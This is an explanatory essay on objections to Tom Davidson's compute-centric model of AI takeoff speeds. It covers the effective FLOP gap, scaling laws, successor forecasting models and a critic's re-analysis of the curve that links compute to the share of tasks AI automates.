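# Objections to treating effective compute as the driver of task automation

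## How the model turns effective compute into automated tasks

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to being able to do practically all of it. A short takeoff leaves little time to notice warning signs or study the systems that come just before the powerful ones. Some forecasters estimate the length of takeoff from computing power, assuming that the share of human tasks AI can perform rises smoothly with "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Critics have five main objections. They doubt the assumed curve from compute to tasks, and they argue that new algorithms can do things that extra compute cannot, that data is a separate input, that an AI able to do a task may not do it dependably, and that rebuilding work around a new technology takes time.

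Much of this criticism targets Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. The research group Epoch AI coded the simulation behind that estimate, the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how the result changes.

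### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and forecasters measure the size of a training run by the number of FLOP it used. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. The largest training run Davidson knew of in 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, a little over two OOMs more.

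A raw count leaves out the algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a FLOP in 2025 buys more than a FLOP did in 2020. Davidson folds this into a multiplier that he calls software. If the algorithms of some later year could train a given system with half the FLOP it would have needed in 2020, software stands at 2 and every physical FLOP counts double. Effective compute is then a product of three things:

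effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software, so their growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's text, gives an illustrative example in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. These rates compound continuously, so 110% means a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a millionfold increase (six OOMs) takes about 13 years.

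### The assumption about 2020

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the algorithms of 2020. He defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumes that experts given this compute in 2020 would succeed if they had two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. His median guess for the size of that run is 10³⁶ FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude above PaLM's.

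Discoveries made after 2020 therefore affect the calculation only by lowering the number of physical FLOP the run requires. Better training methods and extra chips both count as more effective compute, and the calculation doesn't depend on anyone finding a new paradigm. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the framework thus ranks every AI, existing or future, on a one-dimensional scale, where more effective compute means more intelligence.

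The figure of 10³⁶ comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, by comparing training with processes in nature. These ranged from the computation in one human brain to that in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. Her median estimate was 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson added one order of magnitude because he considers AGI harder to achieve.

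### What 20% of tasks means

To put weaker systems on the same scale, Davidson measures partial ability in terms of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a workflow that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. Manual jobs include cognitive tasks too. When a plumber fixes a leak, inspecting it, working out the cause and deciding what to do next are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not. Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means a fifth of cognitive work by value.

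"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI performs the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" adds a condition about quantity. If people write a billion emails a day, AI that writes emails well can perform the task, but it can automate the task only when there is enough computing power to run copies that would write more than a billion a day.

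Davidson concedes that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to cross a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. This figure assumes a $100 trillion world economy, half of which goes to labour, and takes a fifth of that half.

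### The distance: four orders of magnitude

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson puts the 20% threshold at 10³² effective FLOP and AGI at 10³⁶, so his best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude. The simulation interpolates between these two points to get the requirements for the percentages in between. Davidson uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape with a rising tide, where arithmetic is already under water and science is still dry. In this picture, the gap is how far the tide must rise to go from covering a fifth of the landscape to covering all of it.

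Davidson had little evidence for the size of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2, and after trying both models he guessed that two more steps like that might cross the gap, which comes to about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size suggest a much smaller gap. In the data he used, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolated a very long way, that gives 120 extra points for a brain ten times bigger, and a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. Davidson discounts this estimate because it treats ability as a single quantity and ignores the chance that a limited AI might be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others.

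Two more considerations imply different sizes for the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of all work and AI that can do all of it. If simple tasks need training on stretches of work that last seconds and the rest need training on stretches that last months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. But firms find it awkward to hand part of a job to a machine, so an AI good enough to take over a fifth of all work with little rearranging may be only slightly less capable than one that can do everything. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

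### The speed, and three answers

With the distance in OOMs and the speed in OOMs per year, the length of takeoff is a division:

interval ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

Davidson's first pass leaves out any help from AI itself. He assumes that once investors "wake up" to what the technology is worth, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. World spending on those chips doubles about every three years, FLOP per dollar doubles at the same rate at first, and software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 after the share of chips reaches its ceiling. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year, so four OOMs take about eight years.

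The Full Takeoff Model replaces those steady rates with a simulated economy. At each time step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and AI takes them over in ordinary production, hardware research and software research. Faster research and a richer economy then raise effective compute at the next step. A more careful treatment of human investment, including bottlenecks that the first pass ignored, lengthens the interval from eight years to about twelve. AI's own contribution then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5, to the model's five years.

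| Estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full simulation, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full simulation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Monte Carlo, median | 2.9 |
| Monte Carlo, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 |

The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo analysis that ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. They count only runs that reach full automation by 2100. The median interval is shorter than five years for two reasons. First, the procedure replaced any draw implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson thought plainly false. These draws tended to combine an easy AGI with a wide gap, which puts the 20% threshold at the level of existing systems. Without them, the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median interval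 to about four years. The rest of the reduction comes from draws in which AI research is easier to automate than the economy at large. In those draws, AI already does much of the research by the time it reaches 20% of general tasks, so the crossing starts at high speed.

The result depends most on how much compute AGI requires, and second most on the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹, the median interval fell to 1.7 years. The median interval rises to 4.3 years for tasks in hardware and software research alone. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on a development version of the model's website, gives 3.6 years for the general economy.

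Lowering the 20% threshold while keeping the AGI threshold at 10³⁶ widens the gap between them and lengthens takeoff. But AGI arrives sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has more years to speed up research. An objection that lengthens takeoff therefore doesn't necessarily delay AGI.

Compute can also improve an AI's performance after training. An AI that generates many answers and submits the best can match one with a much larger training run. OpenAI found that making 100 attempts at a maths problem, with a check to pick the best, helped as much as using a model 30 times bigger. Davidson estimates that anyone with enough compute for a 10³⁶ FLOP training run could also run about ten trillion AGIs. He thinks this spare capacity could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. If so, AI could readily automate everything before anyone had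 trained an AGI in his strict sense.

### What AI could do and what it does

All of these figures measure the modelled interval, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%. The realised interval runs between the dates on which AI in fact does 20% and 100% of them. What separates the two is the deployment lag, the delay between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it at work:

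realised interval = modelled interval + lag at 100% − lag at 20%

A constant adoption lag, however long, delays takeoff without changing its duration. If firms take ten years to adopt AI at both the start and the end, takeoff begins and ends ten years later. Takeoff lasts longer if lags grow, for instance if regulators resist automating the last and most sensitive tasks. It is shorter if lags shrink, as they would if more capable systems took less work to integrate.

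Davidson expects the impact of AI to unfold more slowly than its capabilities, except that systems well beyond human ability might remove the obstacles, and then most of the impact could come at once. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he calls the speed of impact probably the more important question, but harder to forecast because it takes further guesses about regulation, physical equipment and the work of integrating AI.

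### What the 2023 report leaves out

Several of the objections start from limitations that Davidson listed himself, and for most of these he said which way he thought they would shift the answer.

- The model has compute and software as inputs to AI development but neither data nor training environments. Takeoff would be slower than predicted if good data takes long to accumulate and faster if it comes quickly. Davidson noted that the stock of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, as his other inputs were.
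- Capabilities improve continuously as inputs grow. If progress comes in jumps, AI could cross even a wide gap quickly. He put about 6% on a large jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates arriving in one go.
- AGI comes from improving and scaling existing machine learning, with no new algorithmic paradigm. His strongest case for a slow takeoff has the need for one among its unmodelled bottlenecks.
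- There is no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, and none while people whose tasks AI has taken over move to other work. Lags would delay the help that early systems give to research, which slows takeoff, though longer lags for weak systems than for strong ones would speed it up. He expected only small lags inside AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers.
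- Investment follows rough assumptions about spending before and after the "wake up". The model has no account of what companies stand to gain.

The numbers are also three years old, and some of the inputs have proved badly wrong. Cotra and Davidson forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold, according to a report card by John Crox discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which grew about threefold a year instead of the forecast 30%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, before any gain from software. Chip performance per dollar accounts for 0.17 OOMs of that.

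Growth of 10.7-fold a year is slightly more than one OOM, so four OOMs would take about four years without any help from AI, half of Davidson's first-pass figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own successor to the Full Takeoff Model, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the older model with updated inputs puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's median in 2023 was 2043.

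The 2023 results remain the reference point here because the objections target them and because faster input growth doesn't change the model's structure, which newer models keep. When Epoch AI announced GATE, a later model of AI and the economy, it explicitly stated the assumption that any task becomes automatable once enough compute and innovation accumulate. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models the automated share of AI research as an S-shaped curve that rises with effective compute. It also lists the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts, along with the measurement of algorithmic progress.

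An objection can change a forecast of this kind in four ways. It can change the size of the gap, with each extra OOM adding two years at Davidson's average speed or about one at the recent pace. It can change the speed, if something other than compute holds progress back. It can change the shape of the curve between the two anchors, which does not affect the simple division but does affect the simulation, because tasks that AI takes over early speed up research for the rest of the crossing. It can also change the delay between capability and use, which affects only the realised interval unless the delay occurs within AI research itself.

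## The case for effective compute as the driver

Forecasters who build their models around effective compute argue that compute, adjusted for better algorithms, has predicted AI progress better than anything else. They know that AI also needs data, skilled engineers and good ideas, but argue that they can express these inputs in the same unit.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

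loss ≈ k × compute^(−α)

Kaplan and colleagues measured α, the exponent relating loss to compute, at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and some of their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the most from a compute budget by increasing model size and the amount of training text in proportion.

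*GATE*, the paper on Epoch AI's economic model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), rests much of its case for effective compute on scaling laws, which let a developer train a few small models and predict the loss of a large one. It also cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In Sutton's account, researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped in the short term but mattered less in the long run than more computation.

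Scaling laws describe a model's loss, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) offers a reason to connect that loss to the work that automation forecasts are about. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the many techniques developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. He wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and he published OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

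In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) saw these figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that larger and better training runs still produce gains. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

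The figures are good news for anyone who expects progress to continue, but they fit a simple scaling law badly. If compute grows at a steady rate, a power law gives the same percentage cut in loss every year, so the absolute cuts should shrink. One possible explanation is that software, which counts toward effective compute, started to improve much faster. We can't tell from the figures whether this happened, because they plot loss against date rather than compute.

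Broader measures of ability have also risen in small steps. Epoch AI tracks the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, the record rose from 144.6 to 158.6 through eight successive record-holders, none of which beat its predecessor by more than 2.8 points. This again measures progress by date rather than against effective compute, which was growing quickly during the period.

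### The rising tide

AI's abilities could still change suddenly as loss falls, since a particular task may go from impossible to easy over a narrow range of compute. The modellers' answer depends on there being many tasks. Suppose each task has a threshold, the level of effective compute at which AI becomes able to do it. The automation curve then shows the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below the current level. If the thresholds are spread over several orders of magnitude, the curve climbs gradually even though AI masters each task abruptly.

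Moravec's landscape illustrates those thresholds, with the height of the ground representing the computing power a task needs and the water level representing the computing power available. In the version he published in the late 1990s, arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are peaks. People find the peak tasks easy because these abilities mattered for survival over a very long time. Computers had flooded the lowlands half a century earlier and put clerks who did sums for a living out of work. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another fifty years.

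Moravec's best evidence came from chess. The rating of the strongest programs rose from about 800 (beginner level) in 1956 to over 2700 (world champion level) in 1997. Over that period, programmers contributed a handful of good ideas, while the number of move sequences their machines could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also used computing power to explain why much of AI research had stagnated. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but most AI researchers kept using machines that ran about a million instructions a second, because they spent their budgets on cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

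*GATE* also cites a forecast that Moravec made in 1976. He estimated that the part of the human brain that handles sight was 1.6 million times more powerful than the machines then used for computer vision. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would close that gap in about 40 years, which puts human-level vision at around 2016. *GATE* describes the forecast as remarkably accurate. However, chess and vision are only two of many tasks, and both suited computers that could search or learn from many examples.

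### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

The spread of the effective compute thresholds determines how long automation takes to rise from 20% to 100% of tasks. Davidson put this spread at four orders of magnitude by weighing several rough estimates, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* called hand-wavy.

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|
| Limits of the best AI in 2022 | under 9 |
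| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 |
| Order in which AI masters language benchmarks | more than 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 1 to 2 |
| Chimpanzee and human brains | about 1 |
| Training on long tasks | more than 5 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller, no figure |

Davidson thought that a training run 300 times larger than the biggest of 2022, or about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would still not produce AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. If AGI takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP, the gap between that level and AGI must be under nine orders of magnitude.

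The benchmark figure comes from extrapolating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to larger versions. If those trends hold, mastering some language benchmarks would take about four orders of magnitude less training compute than mastering others. Tasks across the economy differ from one another more than language benchmarks do, so Davidson expected a wider gap for them.

Davidson's comparison with IQ suggests that a brain ten times bigger would be enough to cross the gap, but converting brain size into training compute requires a further assumption. Under Hoffmann's rule, a model ten times bigger also trains on ten times more text, so it needs 100 times more compute, or two orders of magnitude. If training is instead compared with the computation a brain performs while learning over a lifetime, a brain ten times bigger uses only ten times more, or one order of magnitude.

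In a post about a draft of his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson makes a similar argument from chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if optimised for them, so a model three times bigger, with about ten times the training compute, might cross the whole gap between doing 20% of the tasks and doing all of them. The increase needed could be smaller still, because the tenfold figure includes three times more training data, whereas people spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do.

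The estimate from long tasks is based on how much thinking each training example takes. An example that takes a month of thought uses about 260,000 times as much thinking as one that takes ten seconds, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

The argument from partial automation gives no number. It relies on the premise that firms usually take decades to reorganise a job so that a machine can do part of it. If AI crosses the gap in a few years, firms won't have time to do this, and AI will have to fit into jobs as they are. The argument assumes a quick crossing to argue for a small gap, so it can't by itself support the estimate of a quick crossing.

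Davidson thinks the gap could be wide mainly because AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. AI has an advantage where training data is plentiful, where answers are easier to check than to find, and where mistakes do little harm. With these advantages, it might do a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest. He compares this with farming, where most people worked in 1700. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, but the methods behind those machines came nowhere near automating everything.

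### Compute as a common currency

Compute is not the only thing that makes AI better, so the modellers need a way to account for the other inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who wrote most of the summary of the framework in Davidson's post, argues that compute matters enough to serve as the unit for measuring them. If cleaner text lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the FLOP, it counts as a tripling of compute. Labour can be measured this way too. Kokotajlo imagined giving his colleagues AI systems that matched them at everything and worked 100 times faster, and guessed that their research would advance about ten times as fast.

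Later work defines the software multiplier broadly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden count algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), the programs that surround a model, and techniques that let it think for longer. Forecasters then need to track only two quantities, hardware and software. But under this definition almost any advance counts as more effective compute, so the claim that effective compute drives progress has content only if forecasters measure software on one set of tasks and use it to predict ability on others.

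Davidson replies that the forces that raise compute in his model would also raise the supply of data, because companies that expect large profits will pay for data and AI will do some of the work of producing it. He suggests that a fuller model could have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that better software gets the same ability from less data as well as less compute, so software can keep improving without ever more text.

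Erdil and colleagues admit that the exchange rate between software progress and compute varies. An innovation might halve the compute needed for a model with 10⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and cut it tenfold for one with 10¹⁵. Some techniques also reduce the compute needed for an existing ability without doing much to create new ones. For instance, developers can copy the skills of a large model into a small one, but this doesn't give anyone a better model than the original. Erdil and colleagues keep a single multiplier for software because it is simple and because they judge that few factors predict progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for software.

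### Thinking time in place of training

Davidson's estimates already allowed developers to replace some training compute with compute that AI uses while it works. A chess program, for instance, plays better if it examines more positions before each move. In *GATE* the trade takes this form:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (extra thinking)^(1/m)

Here m lies between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that thinks for 100 times longer performs like one trained with 10³¹. But one technique can usually replace only one or two OOMs of training compute, and combinations rarely replace more than a few, so sufficiently hard tasks still require a bigger training run.

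Thinking time makes the automation curve smoother because AI can do a task at a high price before it can do it cheaply. Suppose a task needs ten times more training compute than the largest existing run. If m is 2, AI can already do the task, but each use costs 100 times more than it would with a model trained on the full amount. Firms will pay this for valuable tasks and wait to automate the others. The price falls as training runs grow and reaches its minimum when a run crosses the task's training threshold.

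### The assumption in later models

The main forecasting models of 2025 and early 2026 keep a curve that rises with effective compute, though they give it different shapes. In GATE the share of tasks AI can do stays at its present level until effective compute reaches a starting point, and then follows a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute:

share = present share + (1 − present share) × (OOMs climbed ÷ gap)

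If AI can do almost no tasks today and needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute to do them all, each order of magnitude adds about 25 percentage points to the share it can do. Erdil and colleagues count extra thinking time as part of effective compute. They chose a straight line because it is easy to work with, and their model can run with any other curve.

The AI Futures Project models the automation of coding inside an AI company as an S-shaped function of effective compute. The curve's ceiling is 105% so that it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute. The forecasters now estimate that level by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon instead of by comparison with the brain. Time horizon is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The forecasters treat progress in data as proportional to progress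 in algorithms. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, has a separate curve that also rises with effective compute.

At METR, Thomas Kwa simplified that model and kept the S-shape, this time for AI research as a whole:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (E₅₀ ÷ E)^v)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the work, and v sets how steep the curve is. Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% of the work takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa uses this shape because it is the simplest that stays between 0 and 1, and because he expects each further unit of capability past the halfway point to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

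Agreement between these models is weak evidence for the assumption, because they are not independent. The AI Futures Project describes its work as part of a line of research from Moravec through Cotra and Davidson to GATE, and Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model.

Tasks that stay out of reach while effective compute keeps growing would count against the assumption. A single such task is weak evidence, since a modeller can always assume it needs more effective compute. It would be much harder to explain a sizeable share of paid work on which AI made no progress over more OOMs than a forecaster's gap allows. Kwa's curve is harder to refute this way because it always leaves some work to people. The assumption would also be in doubt if AI failed at a kind of task through years of scaling, then mastered it with a new method that needed little extra compute and left its other abilities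 unchanged. No single multiplier on compute could describe that method's effect.

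## The objection that the curve from compute to tasks is assumed

Nobody has measured how much effective compute AI would need to do a tenth or half of all cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated two points, 10³² effective FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, and the Full Takeoff Model uses a formula to fill in the rest. Critics object to the formula and to the evidence for the distance between the two points. Some also think the hardest tasks are much further off than the formula or the evidence suggests.

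### How the model fills in the curve

The formula has two inputs. One is the "top", the effective FLOP needed for 100% of tasks, and the other is the effective FLOP gap. It splits the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so one step, called the "unit", is the seventh root of the gap. Each share of tasks then lies a fixed number of steps below the top:

effective FLOP for a share of tasks = top ÷ unit^k

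Here k is 4 for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for 0%, the level at which AI is about to take over its first task. The model interpolates linearly between these levels on the logarithmic scale. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10⁴, so each increase of 1 in k corresponds to a factor of about 3.7.

The table gives the results as powers of ten, so 33.7 stands for about 5 × 10³³.

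| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess (top 10³⁶, gap 10⁴) | Harder late tasks (top 10³⁹, gap 10⁷) | Harder late tasks, critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 0% | 30 | 28.5 | 30 |

A critic who read the code, and discussed the criticism with Davidson, found an odd consequence. Suppose we learn that the last tasks need far more training than we thought, because AI has to learn them by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and not just from text. This is reasonable to suspect, since AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained partly in this way to play StarCraft II, has about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took over four OOMs more compute to train. So we raise the requirement for the last tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹. We have learned nothing about the easier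 tasks, so we keep the 20% level at 10³², which widens the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷.

Each step is now a whole OOM. This makes the last tasks harder by raising the 50% level, as it should, but it also makes the first tasks easier. The 10% level is one and a half steps below the 20% level, so longer steps lower it, and they lower the 5% level even more.

In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can automate 6% of tasks. If we interpolate between the 5% and 10% rows, the effective compute needed to reach that point falls from about 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier. The wake-up can also come earlier when we revise the 20% level upwards. Starting from Kokotajlo's preferred inputs, the critic raised the 100% level from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap between the 20% and 100% levels from 10² to 10⁵. This raised the 20% level too, and the wake-up still came sooner.

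The critic then wrote a different curve, which sets the levels below 20% as fractions of the 20% level and the 50% level as a weighted average of the 20% and 100% levels. With Davidson's best guesses, it gives almost the same numbers as the original. Making the late tasks harder doesn't change the early ones on this curve, and takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 under the original formula. Most of the difference probably comes from the 50% level, which is about 50 times higher on the critic's curve.

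The critic's other re-run goes the opposite way. Suppose 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and a trick then makes the rest possible, much as models reasoned better when people prompted them to write out their working. The gap shrinks to about 1. Under the original formula the steps shrink to nothing, so every task, even the easiest, needs 10³². The wake-up comes three years later, although we have learned nothing about easy tasks. Takeoff lasts just over nine months, and AGI arrives a little over a year earlier than in Davidson's best guess. On the critic's curve the wake-up stays where it was and AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier, but takeoff is only about 0.1 years longer.

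Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% level, we should, other things equal, expect them to be more bunched together below it. That is fair if the tasks are bunched for a general reason, such as AI abilities tending to arrive together. It is less convincing if the reason applies only to the last tasks, as in the reinforcement learning example. The critic answered that Davidson made the gap a separate input because tasks might be bunched in one part of the range and spread out in another. The formula in the code also conflicts with Davidson's own judgement. It makes the climb from 0% to 20% half as long as the climb from 20% to 100%, but he wrote in his report that he expects the climb from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as long as the later one.

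The re-runs suggest that the shape of the curve affects when takeoff starts more than how long it lasts. Switching curves changed the length of takeoff by about 2.4 years in one scenario and hardly at all in the other. Widening the gap from 1 to 10⁷ lengthened it from nine months to more than eight years.

### Whether the structure matches the world

The critic also had a more general complaint, which would apply even to a better curve. One of Davidson's main results is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because useful AI has longer to speed up research. This follows from the model's inputs, but it holds in the real world only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't also delay AGI in some other way.

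In the critic's example, AI turns out to be hard to use for the more demanding tasks, which widens the gap. AI research might also suffer, because AI's output on the tasks it can do would be a poor replacement for scarce human work on the tasks it can't. The critic widened the gap to 10⁷, made research tasks worse substitutes for each other and removed the option of trading training compute for thinking time. With these changes, takeoff was slower and AGI came later, even though the top stayed at 10³⁶.

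Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He argued that AI progress is already fast and will probably be faster once AI can do 20% of tasks. If even ten years at that speed isn't enough, full automation must be far harder than 20% automation. Automating 20% of tasks is itself far beyond the AI of 2023, which had an economic impact of under $100 billion a year. The critic objected that if these premises come from the model, they can't be used to defend it, and if they don't, they need their own support. Takeoff could also be slow without AGI being very hard to develop. AI might automate the easy tasks quickly, but a shortage of data might delay the later ones, and investors might lose interest in the meantime.

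The critic wanted a statement of what the model assumes about the world and when it would fail. Before treating a dispute as a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an analyst checks that there are at least two parties who want different things and are roughly rational. Davidson's report discusses the inputs at length but, in the critic's view, has no equivalent check on the equations that combine them. Davidson pointed out that many readers come to the model without detailed views about the scenarios it describes. The critic thought this made the problem worse, because these readers have no way to notice an assumption they would reject.

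In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer of Davidson's report suggests starting the model in 2012 and checking its forecasts against the following ten years, or weighting tasks by what they earned in 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results change. Either test would be worth doing, but according to the model, AI automated almost nothing in those years, so a good result would be little evidence about how automation goes from 20% to 100%.

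A forecaster who rejects the model still has to assume some relation between progress and automation, usually without stating it. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but still expected reality to differ from it substantially.

 

### Estimates of the gap that are only lower bounds

The reviewer's most serious criticism was of the evidence for the size of the gap, because the size matters more than the shape of the curve. The gap is how much more training AI needs for the hardest paid task than for the easy ones. Some of Davidson's evidence compares levels of skill within one activity, such as the extra compute that takes a Go program from beginner to champion. The reviewer thought this largely irrelevant, because AI has already passed the best people in some activities and barely started on others, so the spread within an activity is a poor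 guide to the spread between them. Using it could overestimate the gap, since only the very best Go players make a living from the game and the climb from beginner level has no economic value. It could also greatly underestimate the gap, because it leaves out activities that are hard for AI from the start.

The reviewer pictured intellectual work as a map, much like Moravec's landscape. Each region's area represents the size of its market, and its height represents how hard the work is for AI relative to the people who do it professionally, measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. The reviewer defined the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest points. Davidson's gap is slightly narrower because it starts at the point where AI can already do a fifth of the work, weighted by market size.

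Several of Davidson's estimates are lower bounds on how uneven this map is. Language benchmarks gave more than four OOMs, but they cover a small part of the map, so the whole must be at least as uneven. Brain size and IQ also give a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, because tasks differ in how well they suit machines as well as in how much intelligence they demand of people. The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness. A scaled-up chimpanzee brain might overtake people at everything at about the same time because the two brains are built alike, but AI is built differently and will probably overtake people in some fields long before others.

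Averaging lower bounds is a mistake, because if one argument shows that the gap is at least one OOM and another that it is at least four, the gap is at least four. The reviewer thought Davidson's figure of four came from blending the two kinds of number. The reviewer also noted that the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning might add to the spread among language tasks, which could put the gap above eight OOMs if the economy needs tasks of both kinds. Eight OOMs would take 16 years without help from AI at Davidson's average speed of half an OOM a year, or eight years at the recent pace of about one a year.

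The reviewer's rule of taking the largest bound works only if each bound is sound. The bounds here are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. Davidson's argument from the difficulty of automating part of a job also points to a smaller gap, and it isn't a lower bound. The criticism is a good reason to put more weight on gaps of five or six OOMs, but a weaker reason to expect eight.

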